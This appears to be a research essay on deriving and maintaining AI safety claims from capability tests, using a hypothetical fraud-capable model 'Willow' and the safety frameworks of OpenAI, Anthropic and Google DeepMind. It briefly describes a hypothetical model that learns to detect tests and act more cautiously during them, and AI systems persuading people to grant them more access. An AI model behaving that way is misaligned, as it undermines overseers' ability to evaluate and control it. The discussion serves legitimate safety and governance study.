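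Evaluators can replace tasks gradually, keeping some old ones in each new version to link the scores, much as pooled indices link different benchmarks. The shared tasks must remain private and be neither too easy nor too hard for the models tested on either version. METR would also have to pay people to attempt each new task. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper method, which uses METR's tasks to learn how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for models, then estimates human times for other tasks from that difficulty. But if the answer to a long task leaked, models would start solving it, and the method could then underestimate how long it takes people, distorting comparisons across years.

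The last option is to publish both comparisons, which requires two human baselines. One group would work with the tools of a fixed year, and the other with whatever people normally use now. This costs roughly twice as much, and METR's trial suggests that the fixed-year group will become harder to recruit.

The second baseline could change how people interpret a rising horizon. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take programmers 27 hours without AI and nine hours with current AI tools. A year later, a new model completes half of the tasks that take 54 hours without AI, but programmers with better tools can also do these in nine hours. The horizon has doubled when measured by time without AI, but is still nine hours when measured by time with the tools available each year.

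## Deriving a safety claim from a capability test

A developer whose model fails a test of a dangerous skill may want to conclude that releasing the model is safe. That conclusion is a safety claim, a statement that a system will not cause a specified harm under specified conditions. The test result supports this claim only if certain assumptions hold about the test, the model's future users and the defences they will face. AI companies have written some of these assumptions into their safety policies, often by comparing new models with the tools available, or the pace of research, in a particular year.

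### The premises of the argument

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Willow and worries about investment fraud, in which criminals message strangers and persuade them to put money into a fake scheme. The company wants to claim that Willow will not noticeably increase the amount people lose to small criminal groups in the six months after release.

In the company's test, Willow messages 200 volunteers who play potential victims and persuades four of them (2%) to agree to a pretend payment. Fraud investigators who play the criminal persuade 10%. The company decided in advance that a rate below 5% counts as failing, so Willow fails. The argument for safety then has five premises.

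| Premise | In Willow's case | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model failed the test | Willow persuaded 2% of the volunteers | The model |
| 2. The test brought out its best | Better prompts or more training would not have raised the 2% by much | The model |
| 3. The tasks stand for the harmful activity | Persuading volunteers is enough like defrauding strangers | The link between the test and the world |
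| 4. Users will have no better tools | Criminals will not combine Willow with software that the test lacked | The world |
| 5. Defences will hold | Willow's filters and the banks' payment checks will stop most attempts | The world, including the system around the model |
| Conclusion: the harm is unlikely | Losses will not noticeably rise | The world |

Premise 1 looks secure, but with only 200 volunteers Willow's true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which is the pass mark.

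OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, sets a demanding standard for premise 2. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. If it plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify the model, it should also try training the model further. Even so, OpenAI treats each round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, while a safety claim needs an upper bound. The company testing Willow could allow for this by asking whether the release would still be safe if better prompts doubled the success rate to 4%.

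Premise 3 fails in this example because the test measures success per conversation, while harm also depends on the number of conversations. A criminal team that holds 1,000 conversations a month and persuades 10% of people finds 100 victims. If the same team used Willow to hold 50,000 conversations a month and persuaded 2% of people, it would find 1,000. The team would find ten times as many victims even though Willow is only a fifth as persuasive as the investigators. The company chose the wrong pass mark, and more careful elicitation would not have revealed the mistake.

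Premise 5 can matter just as much. If banks block 90% of the payments, 100 of those 1,000 people lose money. If criminals learn to avoid some of the checks and the banks block only 80%, the number rises to 200, even though Willow hasn't changed. Changes like this can make a safety claim false even if it was sound on the day of release.

A long chain of premises is also less certain than any single premise in it. A company that is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and has independent reasons for each, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. If any premise is false, the test no longer gives a good reason to expect safety, although harm will not necessarily follow.

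### Arguments from weakness and arguments from safeguards

Some safety arguments don't need all of these premises. If Willow could not persuade anyone under any conditions, the banks' checks would not matter, and if no criminal could get access to Willow, its persuasiveness would not matter. OpenAI lists several claims that a developer might defend about a model's capabilities or its deployment. One is that the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself. Others are that monitors will catch misuse in time, that only trustworthy people will get access, or that the system gives the model no means of acting.

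In April 2025, OpenAI could still base its safety argument mainly on what its models couldn't do. It wrote that their limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. Because Astra passed the tests that a safe model was supposed to fail, the argument for releasing it had to rest on safeguards, and therefore mostly on premises about the system and the world.

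The announcement also shows how much a capability threshold can depend on the environment. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Whether a future model meets this description will depend partly on how well protected those systems are by then.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers gather evidence for such arguments. The least demanding method is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, domain experts can name a bottleneck, a step that stops most people from causing the harm, and evaluators can test whether the model helps with it. For investment fraud, the bottleneck might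 be getting stolen money out of the banking system. If Willow gave no help there, its skill at conversation would matter less, provided the experts had picked the right step.

The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the harmful activity. Evaluators could ask one group of volunteers to run a mock scheme with Willow and another to run it without the model, then compare how much pretend money each group collects. This would have revealed the effect of volume that the original test missed. It would also have measured what people and the model can do together, though it costs far more than a benchmark.

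Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a real safety argument as numbered claims. In the part on models that might act against human interests, the first claim is about the models themselves, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The fifth is about the company's systems and practices, that safeguards would probably mitigate several kinds of catastrophic harm. The seventh is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that nobody has overlooked an important route to harm. Most safety arguments, including the one about Willow, need this premise, but few state it.

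Outside reviewers can disagree with the reasoning, the conclusion or both. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

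### What the companies compare their models with

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument. Most thresholds companies have published describe what a model would add to the world, so the company has to say what the world is like without the model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI still applied it to Astra two weeks later. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines the company's thresholds, called critical capability levels, as levels at which a model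 may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no measures against it.

| Company | Threshold | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research (High) | Its researchers' output in 2024, without a skilled engineering assistant for each of them |
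| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research (Critical) | The pace of progress in 2024, which the model would have to multiply by five for several months |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons | For example, "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |
| Anthropic | Speeding up AI research | The fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and the progress Anthropic would expect without that contribution |
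| Google DeepMind | Speeding up AI research | Historical rates of progress |

The reference years matter because chatbots spread between them. OpenAI compares a new model with the tools of 2021, when a novice had search engines and textbooks. Anthropic's example uses the best models of 2023, which included GPT-4. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give therefore counts as part of the new model's effect in OpenAI's comparison, but as part of the baseline in Anthropic's. The companies' cybersecurity thresholds depend less on dates. OpenAI's High level concerns automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", though what counts as reasonably hardened changes as defenders improve.

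Suppose a small criminal group could steal $10,000 a month through fraud with the tools of 2021, $14,000 with the best AI models of 2023, $38,000 with the other models available today and $40,000 with Willow. Willow adds $30,000 a month compared with the 2021 tools, $26,000 compared with the 2023 models and $2,000 compared with today's other models. The company could report a large effect or almost none, depending on which baseline it chose.

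### Why a developer would fix a year

Comparing models with the tools of a fixed year keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools, and its framework gives the tools of 2021 as an example of that baseline. If "existing" meant available on the day of the assessment, a harm would no longer count as new once a rival made it possible, and OpenAI would have a reason to stop tracking the risk just as it became real.

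A fixed baseline year also lets readers compare assessments of successive models. If Willow adds $30,000 a month relative to 2021 and its successor adds $45,000, the successor helps criminals more. If assessors instead measured each model against the latest rival, the successor might appear to add less only because the rival had improved.

Measuring what Willow adds to the tools of 2021 becomes harder as time passes. Evaluators need people who will work without modern AI, and METR's trial with programmers showed how rare such people can become. Those who agree may have learned some of what they know from chatbots, and ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers. Evaluators would have to recreate the 2021 environment or estimate how people would have performed in it.

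The rest of the world changes too. If banks have introduced much better payment checks since 2021, a model that would have doubled losses then might add little to them now. If people have become used to messages from automated assistants, the same model might do more damage. Choosing a reference year settles which tools the model is compared with, but not which year's defences to assume.

A dated threshold also stops distinguishing between models once every new model is far more useful to a criminal than the tools of 2021. Developers can then no longer use it to decide which models need more protection, but it is still a reason to keep basic safeguards on all of them.

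### Anthropic's research threshold

Thresholds based on a rate of progress can also be ambiguous, a problem Anthropic met three times in 2026. The February version of its policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. According to Anthropic (2026), this could be read as doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate.

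Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily double the rate of AI progress, since they still have to wait for training runs. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which together amount to a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in research. Suppose that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old speed because the easy discoveries were gone, and that AI tools restored the old speed. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but Anthropic reasoned that progress might simply continue at that pace. The rate must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate observed without significant help from AI,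 and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. This matches Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could come to do most of the research without crossing the threshold, although Anthropic has a separate test for models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost.

The next difficulty was deciding when the threshold had been met. METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's acceleration was too close to two to settle the question. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold, though it called that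 assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the company's research is going and the document was about one model.

Whether a model crosses a threshold of this kind therefore depends as much on the company using it as on the model itself. The same model might never produce a doubling in a smaller laboratory with less computing power and fewer researchers to direct it.

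### Marginal risk and rival releases

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible without it. In the fraud example, if the baseline is the other models available today, Willow's marginal contribution is $2,000 a month. Two companies have written rules for arguments based on marginal risk.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

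Anthropic moved towards considering marginal risk in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The present policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations if others do not. If Anthropic decides that the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Where such an argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

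Anthropic's obligations can also become stricter depending on how it compares with its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must provide at least as much protection as they do.

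The argument for counting only marginal risk is that a developer controls only the risk it adds. If criminals can download a free model that helps them as much as Willow would, keeping Willow off the market protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the policy, Anthropic describes this situation as likely enough to prepare for, but not as one that has already arisen.

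The objection to judging a release by how much it raises current losses is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose people lose $100 million a year to a type of fraud, and developers may release any model that raises current losses by no more than 5%. If each release uses the full allowance, the first raises annual losses to $105 million and the second raises them to $110.25 million.

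| Releases so far | Annual losses |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 4 | $122 million |
| 5 | $128 million |
| 10 | $163 million |
| 20 | $265 million |

Every developer can truthfully say that its model added only 5% to losses, yet losses have more than doubled. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach the last row in one year. A limit of 25% above the original $100 million would have stopped the fifth release. Catching this kind of accumulation is the best reason to use a fixed baseline, despite the problems such a baseline develops as it ages. The example is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out how banks would probably respond as losses grew.

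The problem is worse when models are close substitutes. If ten companies offer equally useful models, withdrawing one would change nothing, because criminals would switch to another. Each company can then correctly claim that its marginal risk is zero, even though the ten together may cause a great deal of harm. Only an agreement or a law that covers all ten can reduce the total.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its own standards, but that limit drops if the rival lowers its standards. If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of misuse and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own to 51%. If the rival then dropped to 30%, OpenAI could drop to 31%. The separate condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

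The safety claim depends heavily on whether the background risk is fixed. Anthropic's definition refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. That fits a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall every copy. It fits less well when a rival runs the model on its own computers, since the rival could soon add safeguards or a regulator could require them. A developer that treats such a risk as permanent may make those safeguards less likely.

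Publishing both the absolute risk and the model's marginal contribution makes the argument easier to judge. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the inclusion of both in the August report. For Willow, the company could report that criminals using it would steal $40,000 a month, of which $2,000 would be new. A reader who saw only the $2,000 figure would not learn that the overall situation had become four times as bad since 2021.

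### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models and has legal weight that company policies lack. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly as the public summary of its approach under the Code, and uses the same document to meet California's law on advanced AI.

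The chapter covers companies that provide models, but it calls for them to assess each model as part of the systems in which people might use it. They should consider the architecture of those systems, the software that others may connect to the model, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Evaluators should match the elicitation that misusers could realistically achieve, and the scaffolds and tools that the company expects in ordinary use. Willow's evaluators would therefore need to test it with software that manages thousands of conversations, if criminals could plausibly build or buy it. The Code therefore calls for evidence on premises 2 and 4.

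The Code also lets a company skip some requirements, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, for a model that is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The company has to know the earlier model well enough to compare the two, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The company must also not foresee new routes to harm or know of other differences that would increase the risk.

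This differs from a marginal risk argument because the earlier model must itself be acceptable. A rival's unprotected model would not qualify just because it was already on the market. But small increases can add up under either argument. If each new model may score one point higher than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the tenth new model could score ten points above the original. Comparing every new model with the original prevents this.

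Benchmarks can also miss a model's new abilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on traditional tests. For example, a version of Willow that was slightly less persuasive but could make phone calls would pass a test that compared only text conversations.

### The case for context-free thresholds

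Advocates of context-free thresholds would tie the safety requirement to a measured property of the model, such as its pretraining loss or its score on a fixed set of tests. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions. Its general capabilities must be behind those of the best models of a stated date, such as early 2024. It must score substantially lower than those models and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous skills. The developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

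This policy also names a date, but unlike OpenAI's comparison with 2021, it lets an evaluator run a model from early 2024 and the new model on the same test today, if the old one is still available. The evaluator doesn't have to recruit people who will work without AI or imagine how the new model would have fared in an environment that no longer exists.

The main advantage of such a threshold is that a developer can check it before release. Premises about users and defences are predictions, while a test score is available as soon as the test ends. Regulators can also repeat the test and apply the same limit to every company, which is harder to do with judgments about real-world effects. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

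Developers also can't avoid a threshold on the model by promising to restrict who uses it. Willow's developer could argue that it will sell the model only to banks, which will use it to train their staff to recognise fraud. Even a very persuasive model looks harmless in that setting. But a bank employee might misuse it, a thief might copy the weights, or the company might open it to the public a year later under commercial pressure. A limit on persuasiveness would apply in all these cases.

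Those who prefer context-indexed measures can reply that whether a limit indicates safety depends on real-world conditions. A score from early 2024 is a reasonable safety limit because people widely used models at that level without causing a catastrophe, given the scaffolds and defences of the time. Anyone who relies on that limit today assumes that scaffolds and defences have not changed for the worse. The argument still depends on premises about users and defences, but whoever chose the limit has already assumed them, and they may go unexamined for years.

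A fixed limit can also be too strict or too lenient. It would restrict a persuasive model even if the system around it can only label photographs, or even if anyone can download a stronger model. It would pass Willow, which succeeds only 2% of the time but is dangerous because of the number of conversations it can hold. METR acknowledges in its condition about chemical and biological data that a general score can miss a specialised model.

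These replies are good reasons not to treat a low score as proof of safety, but they do not remove the problem of the convenient excuse. A regulator could instead use the context-free threshold to decide how much a developer must show. A developer whose model scored below it would need only a brief check for specialised training and unusual uses, while one whose model scored above it would have to defend all five premises for the settings in which people might realistically use the model, including after a theft. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence, in which developers start with low-effort comparisons between models and move on to bottlenecks and simulations if those comparisons cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

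Under such a rule, Willow's developer could still argue that it would sell only to banks, but it would have to show how it would keep everyone else out. The brief check would have to include a question about volume, or Willow would never reach that stage.

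## Keeping a safety claim valid as the world changes

The claim about Willow covers the six months after its release. Even if the test was accurate and all five premises were true on the first day, the claim could be false by the fourth month. By then, the company might have loosened its filter, criminals might have written better software for managing conversations, and banks might have changed their payment checks.

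### When the system is no longer the one evaluators tested

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. The company might rewrite the system prompt or replace a filter without changing the model. It might also send some requests to a cheaper model or store the model's weights less precisely to save money. If Willow's developer loosened the filter because it was blocking honest sales messages, more fraudulent messages might get through too.

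Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could match the model answering their requests to the one in the developer's safety report. They could not do this for any of the nine developers studied, although seven publish numerical safety results. For example, customers can request a version of GPT-5 with a date in its name, but OpenAI reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" without stating which dated version it had tested. Anthropic came closest, by stating that it had tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.7. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities, however, are the highest from several internal versions, which is cautious but does not describe the released model exactly.

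A model can change substantially while its name stays the same. Over 19 months, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A business that tested the first release and kept using the name would have ended up relying on test results for a model it was no longer using.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also found that none of 13 providers (seven that develop models and six that host them) published enough information to connect a safety evaluation to the system that users reach. The researchers ran four small experiments on live systems, including one that lasted 30 days and used settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary with time, the language of the request and the service hosting the model, but the researchers could not tell whether a new model,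 a new filter or something else was responsible. The experiments did not show that the systems became more dangerous.

An evaluator can look for silent updates by sending the same private prompts every week and comparing the answers. However, six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research or auditing. Developers could also make checking easier. For example, the hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later confirm that the version hasn't changed.

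### Models that learn from their users

Developers usually train a model, fix its weights and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. Its hypothetical example is a programming assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever someone accepts or rejects a suggestion.

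CodeBot passes its safety tests and then spends six months working with customers. Some are security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns how to exploit those flaws. Others object when it refuses a request, and most of them have honest reasons, so CodeBot learns to refuse less often. Its capabilities and propensities have both changed, although nobody attacked it and the developer didn't decide to change it.

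If a chatbot looks up notes about earlier conversations, the company can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one learned pattern from a model's weights. Testing CodeBot more often could cause another problem, because it might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

In January 2026, the Initiative judged that leading models did not yet learn from users in this way at scale, so CodeBot illustrates a future problem. A developer could prepare by keeping a copy of the tested model and comparing the current one with it. The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to monitor the internal features that produce a model's refusals. If they could identify 50 of these features, they could check them after every update instead of sampling from an endless range of prompts. The tools for this are not yet mature.

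### New tools and permissions

An organisation can also invalidate a claim by connecting an unchanged model to something new. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances from permissions to use them. The accounting firm's email assistant gains an affordance when the firm connects it to a tool for sending messages, and a permission when the firm lets it send them without an employee's approval. A test in which an employee checked every message would provide little evidence about the assistant once it had that permission.

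Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations to give AI systems more of both. Checking every message takes the accounting firm time, and after several hundred good replies the checks may seem pointless. Each small extension looks reasonable, but together they can produce a system that nobody has tested. Future systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, so an assessment should cover reachable capabilities, which are those a system could gain from its current position.

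The playbook recommends asking whether a task requires each affordance, considering every action the affordance would make possible, and then granting only the permissions the task needs. Changes to the assistant's tools and permissions are easier to detect than silent updates because someone inside the organisation has to make them. The firm can keep a list of both and require a new assessment before anyone adds to it. A growing number of exceptions to the approval rule would be a warning that the original safety claim is becoming less well supported.

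### When people learn to use the same model better

Users may improve a model's performance long after its release without help from the developer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as connecting a model to tools, improving its prompts, building scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by asking how much more computation a developer would need in training to get the same improvement:

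> compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the original model. C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique as the original does with it. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore at least 20, while the extra training used only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

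Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made the model up to 100 times or more as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also applied only to particular tasks. For example, a calculator would help Willow with arithmetic but would not make it more persuasive.

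These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built several of the techniques, including tool use and step-by-step reasoning, into their products. Newer results show large gains are still possible. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning between moves, and models did better on software tasks when AISI raised their token limits. Neither result is expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, so we can't use them to tell whether such improvements have become larger or smaller since 2023.

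Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level evaluators consider dangerous. Willow's developer could build one by assuming that users will eventually double Willow's 2% success rate. The developer should then watch for anyone who gets more than 4%, including outside researchers and people who share prompts online.

### When an expensive task becomes cheap

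Some safety claims depend on cost. A model may be capable of a harmful task, but running it may cost more than the criminal would gain. This argument weakens quickly as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved the same score for $0.0004 a question.

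Suppose a criminal would have to spend $100,000 a month on conversations with Willow to steal $40,000 a month. The scheme would lose money today. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the monthly cost would drop below $40,000 in a little over four months, before the six-month safety claim expired. After a year, it would be about $7,700.

The date depends on the estimate of how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall five- to tenfold a year. At the lower rate, Willow would become profitable for criminals after almost seven months, and the claim would just remain valid. Roodman and Bye also find that prices fall fastest soon after a level of performance first appears, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the fastest rate, fraud with Willow would become profitable in about two and a half months. Developers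 make many safety claims about new models, when protection from high prices is the least lasting.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) explains that the estimates come from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They are less informative about the cost of completing a whole real-world task. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work also involves failed attempts, scaffolding and people who check the results, and these costs may fall more slowly. Criminals might spend less on checking, though, because sending a stranger a badly written message does them little harm. A developer whose safety claim relies on fraud being expensive should therefore track the cost of a successful fraud as well as the price per token.

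### Attackers with agents

In the autumn of 2026, for example, attackers adopted better tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using security-testing software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers.

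This software is a scaffold, so its spread is a real case of users getting tools that an earlier test might have lacked. The agents exploited known kinds of weakness, but they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. An evaluator who asked only whether a model could do something attackers could not already do would have missed this increase in risk, just as Willow's test missed the effect of volume.

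The NCSC also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the agents were easy to detect because they generated so much activity. Those findings depend on today's tools, and the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. A developer whose safety claim assumes that defenders will notice attacks should therefore watch for them.

Official reports are useful but can arrive late. The rise began in September, but the NCSC did not describe it publicly until November 24, so a developer that relied only on such announcements could have kept using an outdated claim for more than two months. On December 1, the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations that progress in leading models had changed the risks for all of them.

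### How defenders can make a claim safer

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The head of the NCSC said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation of such flaws.

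Suppose researchers find a flaw in widely used website software with the help of an AI model, and the developers release a fix the same week. Attackers can compare the new code with the old to work out what was wrong, and AI agents can help them do this quickly.

The discovery would then make unpatched sites easier to attack and patched sites harder. Within a few days, the same model could therefore pose more risk to one company and less to another. A safety claim covering all websites would have to account for how quickly their owners install fixes.

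Attackers may have the advantage for a while. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, while a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

Many useful defences do not involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for changes that reduce the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It divides these changes into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against Willow's fraud, avoidance could mean making it harder for criminals to obtain people's phone numbers, defence could mean delaying large payments to new recipients, and remedy could mean refunding victims quickly.

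Adaptation can outweigh an improvement in the model. In the earlier example, Willow persuaded 1,000 people a month and banks blocked 90% of the payments, so 100 people lost money. If better prompts double the number persuaded to 2,000 but the banks learn to block 97% of the payments, only 60 people lose money. The developer's old claim would then overstate the risk, and the developer might be able to relax a filter that had been blocking honest users.

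Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why society cannot rely on controlling access to AI capabilities. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few companies able to build it, but to track a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as that capability becomes cheaper. As an early example of falling costs, Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

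Toner recommends preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its spread to everyone else. Suppose the buffer lasts twelve months and banks need nine months to introduce a new payment check. If they start immediately, they finish three months early. If they recognise the danger six months late, criminals have the capability for three months before the check is ready. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and evaluators can help banks start sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities.

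Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or companies could take years to improve their security. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Why released weights are the hardest case

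When a developer releases a model's weights, evaluators can keep the exact version they tested, because a downloaded copy does not change unless its owner changes it. But the developer gives up most of its means of responding to later changes in the world. It cannot monitor everyone's use of the model, cut off criminals, recall copies or require everyone to use its filter.

Suppose Willow's developer releases the weights in January with a filter that works well. In March, someone retrains the model so that it no longer refuses requests to help with fraud. In June, another person connects it to a telephone service, and the following year a new scaffold lets it hold thousands of calls at once. The developer's safety claim has to cover all of these environments, including ones nobody could have tested in January. If the developer had kept the weights, it could have responded to each change by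 updating the filter or restricting access.

Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. Weights can also become public without the company intending it, as when Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving researchers access on request. Developers that keep their weights private should therefore ask which of their safety claims would still hold if the weights were stolen.

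Changes in the wider world can also shorten the time defenders have to adapt. In a 2025 review of its work, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If that gap persists, defenders have about a year or less after a capability appears in the best models before people can run a model with the same capability at home.

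Once someone releases a stronger model, a developer's safety claim about its own released weights matters less for marginal risk, because criminals then have little reason to use the old model. But the total risk may still be unacceptable, and nobody may release a stronger model in the relevant field. An argument for releasing weights therefore has to rely mainly on the model's lack of dangerous ability, with a generous margin, or on defences that will work whatever people do to the model. Abraham and Bucknall designed their disclosure rules for companies that host models and left released weights to future research.

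### Writing down what would end the claim

The simplest precaution is to publish each assumption together with an observation that would cast doubt on it. For Willow, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The company still runs the system it tested | Answers to a fixed set of private prompts change | Find the cause and repeat the affected tests |
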